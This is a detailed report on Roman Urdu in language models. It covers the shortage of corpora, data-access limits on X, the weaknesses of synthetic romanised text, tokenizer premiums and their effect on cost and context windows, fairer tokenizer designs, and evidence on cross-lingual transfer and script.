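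It can be hard to find people to do this work. Alam and Hussain had to recruit 300 contributors themselves because Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers pay people for small tasks, didn't operate in Pakistan and few of its workers knew Urdu well enough. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues relied on volunteers and offered co-authorship to anyone who labelled at least 100 documents. Even so, only 13% of the lines had more than one annotator, which limited how well the team could check for mistakes.

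Labels need checking because they are often wrong. *An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu* (2026) describes a recheck of a corpus of Facebook comments in Urdu script. The researchers changed the labels of 500 comments, about 6.6% of the total, some from "offensive" to "not offensive" and others the opposite way. Roman Urdu is probably no easier to label, since annotators also have to work out which words the writer meant to spell.

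### Why social media posts became harder to get

Twitter, now called X, used to be an especially useful source of informal text because its posts were short, public and easy to download in bulk. From 2021, academic researchers could apply to collect up to 10 million posts a month for free. In 2023 the company replaced this programme with paid plans, which at first cost $100 a month for 10,000 posts or $5,000 a month for a million.

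At those prices, collecting the 90,000 tweets behind HS-RU-20 would have taken nine months on the cheaper plan. A corpus of 3 million Roman Urdu tweets would have cost $15,000 if every downloaded tweet were usable, or about $270,000 if only one in 18 were, as with HS-RU-20. Good search terms could reduce the larger figure a lot, but few university groups working on Urdu could probably afford even $15,000. X has since revised its plans, so these figures show the scale of the change, not current prices.

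Researchers are limited by X's rules as well as by cost. Unless the company agrees, its terms prohibit scraping, which means using a program to collect posts without going through X's paid service. In June 2025 X also barred developers from using its posts to train "foundation or frontier" models, the large general models behind chatbots. That rule probably doesn't cover a small hate-speech classifier, but it is less clear whether it covers a small general-purpose language model for Roman Urdu.

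Sharing a finished corpus is difficult too. Twitter's rules have long limited researchers mostly to publishing post IDs rather than the text, so anyone else who wants the corpus has to download each post again. They can't retrieve posts that have since been deleted or made private, or posts from suspended accounts. The corpus therefore shrinks over time, and two teams can test their programs on different versions of it. For abuse research, the loss is unlikely to be random, because platforms delete abusive posts and suspend the people who write them.

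Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that researchers are no longer allowed to use an older Twitter dataset for testing language identification, and that data owners are increasingly withdrawing permission to use their data, especially from high-quality sources. They couldn't find an open social media dataset for their own tests, so they had to include a restricted one.

Researchers also have good reasons not to share posts freely. People who post about their religion or a disability may not expect to appear in a research dataset, and searching for a post's exact words can reveal who wrote it. *Hope Speech Detection in code-mixed Roman Urdu tweets* (2025) used posts without contacting the people who wrote them, but shares its data only with researchers who agree to ethical guidelines. This gives the writers some protection but makes it harder for others to check the results.

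### Which Roman Urdu corpora exist

Roman-Urdu-Parl is the largest corpus in the table below. Alam and Hussain published it after their 2017 work, and Butt and colleagues used it to train their converter.

The largest collection of text that people typed themselves is a Twitter corpus of about 3 million sentences and 54.6 million words, which Khalid, Beg and Arshad described in *RUBERT* (2021). *Bilingual Language Modeling, A transfer learning technique for Roman Urdu* (2021), by the same team, says that a tweet needed only a small amount of Roman Urdu to be included, so some of the 54.6 million words must be in English or another language.

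Smaller corpora have labels for particular tasks. One of the best known consists of short texts labelled by sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, such as "Wah je wah" (roughly "wow"), which is positive. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Roman Urdu Dataset* gives the dataset's language only as "Urdu" and has no summary, so someone searching by language could easily mistake it for text in Urdu script. *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* lists other labelled corpora, including a cybercrime corpus organised around Pakistan's electronic crimes law and a large corpus of toxic comments.

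| Corpus | Size | Labels | How the text was made | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Urdu-Parl | 6.37 million sentence pairs | Matching Urdu script | Mostly by program, with spellings supplied by people | Public |
| Twitter corpus, Khalid and colleagues | 3.04 million sentences | None | Typed by users | Released publicly in 2021 |
| ERUPD, Furqan and colleagues | 75,146 sentence pairs | Matching English | Language models, volunteers' chats and an older sentiment set | No download link in the paper |
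| Sentiment set, Hugging Face | About 20,000 sentences | Positive, negative, neutral | Typed by users | Public |
| RU-EN Emotion corpus | 20,000 sentences | Emotions | Typed by users | Unclear |
| Dakshina (Urdu part), Roark and colleagues | 10,000 sentences | Matching Urdu script | Wikipedia text that annotators romanised | Public |
| HS-RU-20 | 5,000 tweets | Neutral or hostile, then offensive or hateful | Typed by users | Unclear |
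| *Hope Speech Detection in code-mixed Roman Urdu tweets* | 4,953 posts | Kinds of hope | Typed by users | Researchers who accept ethical guidelines |

Adding these sizes would overstate the total because the corpora overlap. Furqan and colleagues took about 10,000 of their sentences from an older sentiment collection that Khalid and colleagues apparently also used for training. If researchers train a model on one corpus and test it on another, the test could therefore include sentences from the training data.

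The labelled sets are also very small compared with the text used to pretrain a language model. The hope-speech corpus has 108,249 words, about as many as a novel. That is enough to fine-tune a model already pretrained on some Roman Urdu, but far too little for a model to learn the language from scratch.

### Why converted text is a poor substitute

Since typed Roman Urdu is scarce, researchers often take text in Urdu's native script and have a program rewrite it in Latin letters. This takes little work, and only the amount of Urdu text limits how much they can produce. Khalid and colleagues ran four Urdu corpora, totaling about 15 million words, through a transliteration website and added the results to their tweet dataset.

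The main weakness is that a program usually spells a word the same way every time. A model trained on its output may get many examples of "bohut" (very) but none of "bht". The output also contains little of the slang, typing errors and sudden switches to English that are common in chats, because the original text was usually news or other edited prose. The program also makes mistakes, such as choosing the wrong short vowel, and the model learns from those too.

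Programs that convert Hindi script into Latin letters can misspell English words. Benton and colleagues show five programs' versions of a Hindi sentence about closed schools. Two of them spelled "school" as "scool" because they worked from its sound in Hindi letters. A person typing the sentence would almost certainly use the usual English spelling.

The same study has the clearest evidence that uniform spelling is harmful. Benton and colleagues romanised the same native-script text in two ways, so only the spelling differed. In one version they always used a romanisation program's most likely spelling of a word, and in the other they picked at random from its eight most likely spellings, favouring the likelier ones. They trained a language identifier on each version and tested it on sentences that people had romanised. With the simplest romanisation program, accuracy was 74.0% after training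 on uniform spelling and 87.3% after training on varied spelling. With the most complex program, it rose from 83.7% to 88.7%.

Spelling variety also mattered more than the size of the word list used to train the romanisation program. A program trained on only 265,000 words, with an average of 2.8 spellings each, produced better training text than one trained on 18 million words across 11 languages, with barely more than one spelling each.

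Converted text is even riskier for testing than for training, because it can make a program seem much more accurate than it is on text written by people. The 2023 program from Madhani and colleagues was 80.4% accurate on sentences that people had romanised. When the researchers replaced these with machine-romanised versions, its accuracy rose to 96.0%, because the same converter had produced its training data.

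Having a chatbot write Roman Urdu directly avoids some of these problems but creates others. Furqan and colleagues used models from OpenAI and Anthropic that are now several generations old. The models often mixed up masculine and feminine verbs, such as "rehta" and "rehti" (lives), and sometimes answered in Urdu script. They often didn't produce the amount of spelling variation or English the team asked for, so people had to add it by hand. Newer models probably make fewer grammatical mistakes, but the subject matter was also artificial. The prompts asked for things like a children's story called "Thomas the Train" and a novel inspired by Marvel comics, and a model trained on such stories won't learn much about how people write in everyday situations, such as complaining about a phone bill.

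Real text isn't always better, however. When Benton and colleagues added romanised sentences from MADLAD-400 to their basic training data, accuracy fell slightly, probably because many of the sentences had the wrong language label. The cleaner GlotCC sentences raised accuracy from 82.2% to 86.8%, while synthetic text with varied spelling raised it to 89.4%. Using both gave the best result, 90.5%. These figures are for identifying languages, which depends heavily on spelling. Synthetic text may be less useful for tasks that depend on what people mean, such as recognising sarcasm or a threat.

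## How do tokenizers split Urdu and Roman Urdu, and what does it cost?

The shortage of Roman Urdu text affects a language model before its training begins. Developers first use a program called a tokenizer to build a set of tokens from a sample of text. Strings common in the sample become single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. English dominates most samples, so an English sentence usually breaks into fewer tokens than an Urdu sentence with the same meaning. AI companies generally charge by the token, which makes Urdu more expensive to use.

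### Byte-pair encoding, step by step

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began as a way to compress data. It starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the joined pair to its vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens.

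Suppose the sample contains only the Roman Urdu word for "what". People have written it "kya" ten times, "kia" three times and "keeya" once. The spellings are real, but the counts are invented:

| Step | Most common pair | "kya" (10 uses) | "kia" (3 uses) | "keeya" (1 use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | k, y, a | k, i, a | k, e, e, y, a |
| 1 | y + a, 11 times | k, ya | k, i, a | k, e, e, ya |
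| 2 | k + ya, 10 times | kya | k, i, a | k, e, e, ya |

After two steps, "kya" is a single token, while "kia" still takes three tokens and "keeya" takes four. Two more steps would make "kia" a single token, but "keeya" would still take four. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. The spelling "kyaa", which wasn't in the sample, would be split into "kya" and "a".

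Suppose the sample also contains the English word "the" 100 times, and the vocabulary has room for only two new tokens. The tokenizer would use both merges to build "the" and leave every Roman Urdu spelling split into single letters.

The model then stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and adjusts it during training. The token "kya" gets its own embedding, which the model can learn to associate with questions. For "kia", the model has to combine the embeddings of k, i and a, letters that also occur in thousands of unrelated words. Byte-pair encoding avoids the "unknown" marker that older systems substituted for rare spellings, but the model still has to learn from examples that "kia" and "kya" are the same word.

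Urdu script is also at a disadvantage because most current tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of characters. A Latin letter takes one byte, an Urdu letter two and a Hindi letter three. "Kya" therefore starts as three pieces and کیا as six, so the tokenizer needs more merges to turn the Urdu-script form into one token.

### Token premium and fertility

Researchers use two measures of how finely a tokenizer splits a language:

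Token premium = tokens in the language ÷ tokens for the same content in English

Fertility = tokens ÷ words

In the example above, the 14 words take 23 tokens after two merges, a fertility of 1.64. If everyone had written "kya", the fertility would be 1.

Fertility is easy to calculate because it doesn't require a translation, but it is a poor way to compare languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no agreed definition of a word, and that words can hold very different amounts of information. In Eastern Canadian Inuktitut, for example, one word means "They wanted to catch a walrus". Such a language could have high fertility and still need few tokens overall.

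The premium avoids this problem by comparing translations, but it can be misleadingly low when a tokenizer replaces characters it doesn't cover with a single unknown token, as some older ones do. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, calls this unknown-token collapse. It probably explains why T5, an older Google model, appears to need only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English. Nearly all Chinese characters take three bytes, and T5's vocabulary contains only ten three-byte characters. T5's premium of 1.92 for Urdu looks modest, but it may be too low for the same reason.

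### How many tokens Urdu takes

The best figures for Urdu come from tests on FLORES-200, a set of sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compares ten tokenizers on 997 of the sentences. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) uses 2,009 and includes newer models. The two papers' Urdu figures differ by less than 2% for the two OpenAI tokenizers they both cover.

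Arimbur and colleagues also compared Urdu directly with Roman Urdu. They counted tokens in both scripts for 9,759 Urdu strings from Dakshina, the Wikipedia text that annotators had copied out in Latin letters. Multiplying the ratio of Roman Urdu tokens to Urdu-script tokens by the premium for Urdu script gives a rough estimate of the premium for Roman Urdu. The estimate is rough because the two numbers come from different texts, although both texts are formal.

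| Tokenizer | Urdu script ÷ English | Roman Urdu ÷ Urdu script | Roman Urdu ÷ English (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 6.33 | | |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4.36 | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.16 | 0.67 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 | 3.13 | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 and V4 | 2.37 | 0.88 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.76 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 1.66 | 1.10 | 1.8 |
| Sarvam-30B and 105B | 1.53 | 1.16 | 1.8 |
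| Sarvam-1 | 7.41 | 0.30 | 2.2 |

The figures for GPT-2 and Llama 3 are from Churchill and Skiena, and the rest are from Arimbur and colleagues or calculated from their results.

The premium for Urdu script fell from 6.33 to 1.66 over three generations of OpenAI's tokenizers. Estimates of the premium for Roman Urdu are all close to 2. Roman Urdu took about half as many tokens as Urdu script with GPT-4's tokenizer, but it takes 10% more with GPT-4o's.

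Mizo, a language of north-east India with little text on the web, has a similar pattern. It uses Latin script, but its premium is still between 1.78 and 2.06 with every tokenizer that Arimbur and colleagues tested. Latin letters don't need the extra bytes, but a word still gets its own token only if it is common in the sample.

A tokenizer made for a region can still handle some of its languages badly. The Indian company Sarvam AI built Sarvam-1 for Indian languages, but while its premium for Hindi is only 1.14, its premium for Urdu is 7.41, higher than GPT-2's. The company's later tokenizer, with almost four times the vocabulary, lowered the Urdu premium to 1.53.

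Real Roman Urdu messages may take fewer tokens than formal Roman Urdu. On 13,732 social media posts in Hinglish, which is romanised Hindi mixed with English, the premium was 1.28 with GPT-4o's tokenizer and between 1.20 and 1.49 across all nine tokenizers. The English words in the posts probably explain much of the difference. Casual Roman Urdu also contains a lot of English, so its premium could be similar, though unusual spellings would raise it.

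In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, an audit of programming lessons, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) also found that English words lower the token count. They translated 120 short texts about Python errors into five languages and kept terms such as "TypeError" in English. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English. For the shortest phrases the ratio was 1.65, or 2.11 when they counted only those written mostly in Bengali script.

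The tokenizers of Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B, two open-weight models, used about 4.5 times as many tokens for the same Bengali lessons as for English. Schools with little money or poor internet access could avoid per-token charges by running one of these models on their own computers, but it would have to process nearly three times as many tokens as GPT-4o for the same lesson.

Figures for the newest models are less complete. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured premiums for 124 translations of the same news sentences, but its results table lists Hindi and not Urdu. Hindi's premium was 4.56 with Qwen3's tokenizer, about the same as Arimbur and colleagues found for Hindi with Qwen2.5 on other text, so Urdu's premium probably hasn't fallen much with Qwen3 either. Hindi's premium was only 1.34 with the tokenizer used by Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0, lower than the 1.41 for French.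 Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's tokenizer. Serval tested it through the company's token-counting service, but only on French and Chinese.

### What a premium does to price and memory

With a fixed price per token, a premium *P* has two simple effects:

Cost in Urdu = cost in English × *P*

Content that fits in Urdu = content that fits in English ÷ *P*

The second formula applies because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, known as its context window. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a 128,000-token window holds as much Urdu text as would fit in about 77,000 tokens in English (128,000 ÷ 1.66). With GPT-4's tokenizer, the figure is only about 29,000. For Bengali, Roy and colleagues got about 82,000. This makes little difference to a short chat, but a long document or conversation will reach the limit sooner than it would in English.

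Arimbur and colleagues worked out the price for an imaginary customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 chats a month. Each chat has 800 tokens of input and 400 of output if it is in English. These are the monthly costs at list prices from November 2026, converted from rupees at the study's exchange rate:

| Model | English | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $600 | $996 |
| GPT-5 mini | $100 | $166 |
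| DeepSeek Flash, peak price | $72 | $171 |
| Sarvam 105B | $38 | $58 |

One chat with GPT-4o therefore costs about 0.6 cents in English and 1 cent in Urdu. The choice of model affects the cost more than the language does. Urdu on Sarvam 105B costs a tenth as much as English on GPT-4o. But the extra cost of Urdu can change which of two models is cheaper. At peak times, DeepSeek Flash costs less than GPT-5 mini in English and slightly more in Urdu.

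The example assumes that chats have the same premium as FLORES-200 sentences and that the chatbot replies in Urdu. Many companies send fixed instructions in English with every request, which would narrow the gap. For individuals, the extra cost is tiny. Roy and colleagues estimated that Bengali adds about seven cents per thousand short requests.

Long conversations widen the gap in cost because many programs resend the whole history with every new message. If each turn adds *t* tokens, the total input after *n* turns is *t* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2. At 100 tokens per turn in English, ten turns use 5,500 tokens. In Urdu, with a premium of 1.66, they use 9,130. The ratio stays the same, but the difference grows from 66 tokens after the first turn to 3,630 after ten. Services can charge less for the repeated history if they store it between turns, which is called caching.

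Prices that rise with length can also change the ratio. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro in requests of up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 in longer ones. Serval simulated a conversation that grew by 5,000 English tokens per turn. The French version, with a premium of 1.41, crossed the 200,000-token threshold at turn 29, and the English version crossed it at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

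Comparing companies by their price per token is also unreliable, even for English. Claude's latest tokenizer split an English text into 84,000 tokens, while other tokenizers split it into 52,000 to 54,000. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models produce roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones for the same text, according to *Language Equality has a Price* (2026). A language can have a low premium and still need many tokens, because the premium compares it only with English under the same tokenizer. Someone choosing a service for Urdu would do better to compare what each one charges for a typical Urdu message.

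### Why equal treatment does not remove premiums

Token counts for the same content vary widely between languages even when tokenizers are trained on equal amounts of text, so the small share of Urdu in the samples may not be the only cause of premiums. Arnett and colleagues found this by training about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages, and comparing those with the same vocabulary size.

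The best predictors of the remaining differences were how much the training text resembled the test text, how long the tokens used in the test were, and how many spaces the language needs. Together they accounted for only about 30% of the variation. The resemblance between training and test text may not be a cause at all, because premiums hardly changed when the team retrained the tokenizers for seven languages on translations of the same content.

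Most tokenizers don't let a token extend across a space. In Urdu, "is doing" is three words, "kar raha hai", so it takes at least three tokens under this rule. When Arnett and colleagues dropped the rule, differences between languages shrank substantially.

Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, tested the same change on identical text. The change cut the number of tokens by 14.2% in Hindi, 8.8% in English and 3.0% in Marathi. They suggest that Hindi benefited most because many short grammatical words, such as "ka", "ki" and "hai", stand alone in Hindi but are often attached to other words in Marathi. Urdu shares this grammar with Hindi, so it should benefit too.

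Vocabulary size also matters, but languages need different sizes. Arnett and colleagues found that increasing every language's vocabulary to the same size didn't solve the problem, while choosing a suitable size for each language significantly reduced the differences between them.

A chatbot has one vocabulary for all its languages, so giving one language a bigger share leaves less for the others. Arimbur and colleagues saw this when they tripled the training text for 44 languages in which their tokenizer was worse than GPT-4o's. With the vocabulary size unchanged, the tokenizer became better than GPT-4o's in 33 languages but worse in eight others. It also became slightly less efficient for the languages of India.

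### Does a high premium make answers worse?

Splitting words into more tokens may also make a model less accurate, because the model has more fragments to piece together and less content fits in its context window. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a pattern consistent with this in 16 African languages. The study tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in five subjects and could calculate tokens per word for ten of them. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy tended to be lower in languages with more tokens per word. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 combinations, and in 12 after correction for the number of tests. In the strongest case, each extra token per word went with a drop in accuracy of 18.5 percentage points.

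This doesn't mean that splitting words caused the errors. When a language has little text, it gets few tokens of its own and the model has little to learn from. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that either problem would produce the same pattern. One comparison in their results suggests that tokenization isn't the main limit. DeepSeek's R1 is built on its V3 model and splits text in essentially the same way, but R1 averaged 67.1% in the African languages and V3 averaged 54.0%.

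To separate the two explanations, researchers can train models on the same text with different tokenizers. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, analysed 159 models in nine languages, most of them from controlled sets of this kind. They trained some themselves, including small Urdu-only models. Tokenizer choice affected results. Among the models they trained, average scores differed by 1.7 to 3.8 points within each language and model size.

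However, the number of tokens didn't reliably predict which tokenizer would do better. The team tested 29 measures, including fertility, and the strongest overall correlation with performance was only 0.27. Nearly every measure correlated with better results on some tasks and worse results on others. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), a smaller study, likewise found that the model whose tokenizer split words least had the lowest scores.

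The controlled models were small, with at most about two billion parameters, and many scored close to chance on some tests. The experiments could therefore have missed a modest effect, and larger models might behave differently. Still, a high premium looks more like a symptom of scarce data than the main reason for wrong answers, though it adds cost either way.

### Adding tokens to an existing model

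Developers can add Roman Urdu words to the vocabulary of a trained model. Khalid and colleagues tried this in 2021 with a model pretrained on English. Words that English and Roman Urdu share, such as "driver" and "show", kept their existing entries, so the model could reuse what it had learned about them. The researchers added other Roman Urdu words as new entries and reported significantly better performance.

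A token added to a model's vocabulary has no useful embedding until the model has trained on enough examples of it. That training can also change the existing embeddings, which the model uses for English and everything else. ROMEVA, a 2026 method, adds Roman Urdu vocabulary while keeping the existing embeddings stable.

Some tokenizers split a single character into several tokens. Churchill and Skiena gave such characters their own tokens without further training, by estimating the new embeddings from the model's existing ones. In 12 languages, a small Llama model's internal representations of a sentence were often similar before and after the change, but they didn't test whether its answers stayed as good. The method wouldn't help Roman Urdu, because every Latin letter already has a token.

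Adding tokens may also reduce the premium less than developers hope. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, the premium for French fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. Adding Roman Urdu words would be further complicated by spelling, since each common variant of a word would need its own token.

### Choosing tokens more fairly from the start

Standard byte-pair encoding merges the most common pair in the whole sample, which favours English. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that, before each merge, finds the language that currently takes the most tokens for the same content, then merges the most common pair in that language. In the earlier example with "the", if Roman Urdu took the most tokens, the next merge would be y + a, even though t + h is far more common overall.

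Across 30 languages, the Gini coefficient for token counts fell from 0.064 with the usual method to 0.007, where 0 means that every language takes the same number of tokens for the same content. The average amount of text per token stayed almost the same.

To see whether this harmed performance, they trained models with three billion parameters and tested them in 22 languages, not including Urdu. These models used a hybrid version of the tokenizer, which picks half the merges in the usual way and had a Gini coefficient of 0.015. Accuracy rose in 14 languages and fell in six, mostly by less than the margin of error. This is only weak evidence that performance didn't suffer, because the models weren't much better than chance. In Hindi, for example, they scored 33.9% with either tokenizer, while random guessing would give 30.6%.

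The method could help Roman Urdu only if developers treated it as a separate language. They would need a sample labelled as Roman Urdu, which is hard to collect when language identification misses over a third of romanised Urdu sentences. Ideally, they would also have a small set of translations to compare it with other languages. The method would still create tokens for the most common spellings first, so "kya" would benefit long before "keeya".

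Another option is to let tokens cross spaces. The multi-word tokenizer from Arimbur and colleagues has the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's but uses 21% fewer tokens for Urdu and 6% fewer for English, which would lower Urdu's premium from 1.66 to about 1.4. Arimbur and colleagues work for Havon AI, which developed the tokenizer, and they haven't yet tested a language model trained with it. The tokenizer also uses more tokens than GPT-4o's for code, which would matter to a company building a general-purpose model.

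## What carries over from other languages, and does Latin script help?

A chatbot can answer a question in Urdu even if the answer appeared only in the English part of its training data. This is called cross-lingual transfer, and languages with little text of their own depend on it heavily. Roman Urdu has the same letters as English and many of the same words, which may help transfer. In some tests, models score higher on Roman Urdu than on Urdu script, but in others they score much lower.

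### How languages help and hinder each other

A multilingual model uses one set of parameters for all its languages, so what it learns from one can improve its predictions in another. For example, Hindi and Urdu both usually put the verb at the end of the sentence, so a model that has learned this from Hindi has less to learn from Urdu text.

Shared words help too, because a model can reuse its existing tokens and embeddings for the English words in Roman Urdu. Hindi and Urdu share most everyday words, but a model can use the same tokens for both only if they are in the same script. However, shared spellings such as "main" can mislead a model.

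Languages also compete, because a model has a limited number of parameters. Adding languages can make it worse at each one, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured both the help and the competition in 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained a model on 42 billion tokens of one language. Then they counted how many tokens a second model, trained half on that language and half on another, needed to predict the first language equally well:

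Transfer score = (84 billion − tokens needed) ÷ 42 billion

If the other language makes no difference, the second model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in each language, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5, meaning the languages interfered with each other.

Most language pairs interfered with each other. After the team normalised the scores, the average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language in the study. The team measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

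Urdu wouldn't necessarily be better off in a model of its own. The score compares the mixed model with one trained on 42 billion tokens of a single language, and no such quantity of Roman Urdu exists. When a language has little text, even weak transfer can be worth a lot. Longpre and colleagues express this with a formula for the "effective" amount of training text:

Effective text = own text + Σ (τ × text in each helpful language) + τ_other × all other text

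Here τ is the value of a token from another language compared with one from the language itself. Suppose a language has 100 million tokens of its own, and a related language has 10 billion with a τ of 0.05. The related language then adds the equivalent of 500 million tokens, five times what the first language has. The same 500 million would add only 0.5% to the data for a language with 100 billion tokens. The full formula also gives less weight to text repeated during training.

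Giving particular languages their own τ improved the formula's predictions for mixtures it had not been fitted to (R² rose from 0.66 to 0.82). This suggests that it matters which languages a developer adds, as well as how much text. Competition also became less harmful as models grew, so it may be a minor problem for the largest current models.

The advantage of a shared script is weaker evidence that Latin script helps Roman Urdu than it seems, because languages with the same script often also have a history of contact and many words in common. Longpre and colleagues compared languages as they appear in a web corpus and did not test the same language in different scripts.

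### Do models organise text by language or by script?

If a model had a single internal representation of Urdu, it could apply everything it learned from Urdu script to Roman Urdu. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for this kind of representation in four Llama and Gemma models with one to nine billion parameters. They examined individual neurons and features that a separate program (a sparse autoencoder) extracts from the combined activity of many neurons, and they called both "units".

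To find the units that specialise in a language, the team measured how often each one was active in each language. They rescaled these rates so that they added up to 1, then calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ p(k) × ln p(k), where p(k) is the share for language *k*

With four languages, a neuron that is equally active in all of them has an entropy of 1.39. A neuron with 97% of its activity in Hindi and 1% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.17. The team discarded neurons that were never very active and kept the 1% with the lowest entropy.

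They did this once for sentences in native script and again after a program had romanised the same sentences. To compare the two sets of units, they divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. The result was typically below 0.3, averaging about 0.11 in the smallest Llama model and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. For sets of equal size, 0.25 means that they share 40% of their units. Romanised text shared almost no specialised units with English, so the model didn't just treat it as English. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed the set of units much less, leaving an overlap of about 0.60. These units evidently respond more to the form of words than to their order.

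The team then interfered with the units while the models predicted text, and measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts worse. In one experiment they switched off the units that had survived the shuffling. On Hindi text, perplexity rose 2.8-fold in the smallest Llama model and 4.3-fold in Llama-3-8B, while switching off random units raised it by 6% at most. The smallest model also started to mix scripts within words, writing part of the Hindi word for "tenants" in Devanagari and part in Latin letters.

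Another experiment replaced the activity of units specific to native-script Hindi with its average level for English. Perplexity rose 7.7-fold in Llama-3-8B. In the smallest Llama model it fell by more than two-thirds, but only because the model often switched to English, which was easier for it to predict. Replacing the activity of the units shared by native and romanised Hindi changed perplexity by only 5% or 6% in the Llama models but more than doubled it in Gemma-2-2B, so these shared units don't play the same role in every model.

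These experiments are good evidence that models have units that keep their writing in a particular script. They don't show that separate units cause errors in Roman Urdu, because the interventions used only ordinary text in English, Hindi, French and Chinese. The selection method also picks the most specialised units and leaves out those active in many languages, which may be the ones that carry meaning across scripts.

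Verma and colleagues argue that the separation can't be due to a lack of training data, since the larger models could translate romanised text. Their own scores support this for Russian but not for Urdu. The table gives BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a model's English translation with that of a human one:

| Language | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanised | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanised |
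|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Llama-3-8B did very poorly on the romanised Urdu, possibly in part because of the program used to romanise it. A rule-based converter can't restore the short vowels that Urdu script omits, so its output was probably quite unlike the Roman Urdu that people type. The low scores may therefore reflect the conversion more than how well the model would handle real messages.

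### Evidence that Latin script helps

*RomanSetu* (Husain, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for Latin script. They took Llama 2, an old model trained mainly on English, and trained two versions of it further on about 500 million words each of Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil, Malayalam and English. One version was trained on the Indian languages in native script, and the other on the same text romanised by a program. Both then had the same training in following instructions, each in its own script.

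The romanised version was better at producing text. When translating from English, it averaged 40.8 on chrF after its output was converted back into native script, compared with 37.4 for the native-script version. The chrF score is based on the short runs of letters that a translation shares with a reference translation. The paper's summary table gives 46.87 instead of 40.8, which overstates the gain. This is probably a mistake, because 46.87 matches the native-script version's average when all output was scored in Latin letters.

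Results for understanding were mixed. After instruction training, the romanised version did better on a test of cause and effect (45.5 compared with 37.3) but worse on recognising sentiment (82.4 compared with 88.9). It was also much worse on yes-or-no questions (47.0% compared with 60.0%). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, both versions scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

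Some of the advantage may no longer exist. Llama 2's tokenizer split Hindi script into more than twice as many tokens as romanised Hindi, but newer tokenizers have largely removed that handicap. The scripts of the five languages also record their vowels, unlike Urdu's.

*One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because its models were trained from scratch on either native-script or romanised text. They were encoder models, which analyse text but don't write it. On average, the romanised models did 1.3% worse with one conversion program and 0.5% worse with another, a difference smaller than the normal variation between runs. Romanising merges some words that native script keeps apart, but context usually seems to make the meaning clear.

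For Urdu itself, the main evidence in favour is the medical test from Faheem and colleagues. They asked each model all 7,663 questions twice, once for only the answer and once with an instruction to think step by step first. These are the percentages of correct answers for the three strongest models:

| Model and prompt | English | Roman Urdu | Urdu script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano, answer only | 80.77 | 74.61 | 73.00 |
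| GPT-5-Nano, step by step | 78.70 | 75.01 | 70.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, answer only | 71.78 | 65.83 | 68.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, step by step | 77.79 | 74.13 | 70.15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, answer only | 45.55 | 34.53 | 33.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, step by step | 45.19 | 38.52 | 32.66 |

The paper's abstract and conclusion describe Roman Urdu as "consistently" better than Urdu script, but Gemini did better with Urdu script when asked only for the answer. The results section uses "generally", which is more accurate. Roman Urdu did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, counting three weaker models, but many of the differences were tiny. As a rough guide, a difference of less than about 1.4 points could be chance with this many questions. Only five differences are larger than that, and four of them favour Roman Urdu.

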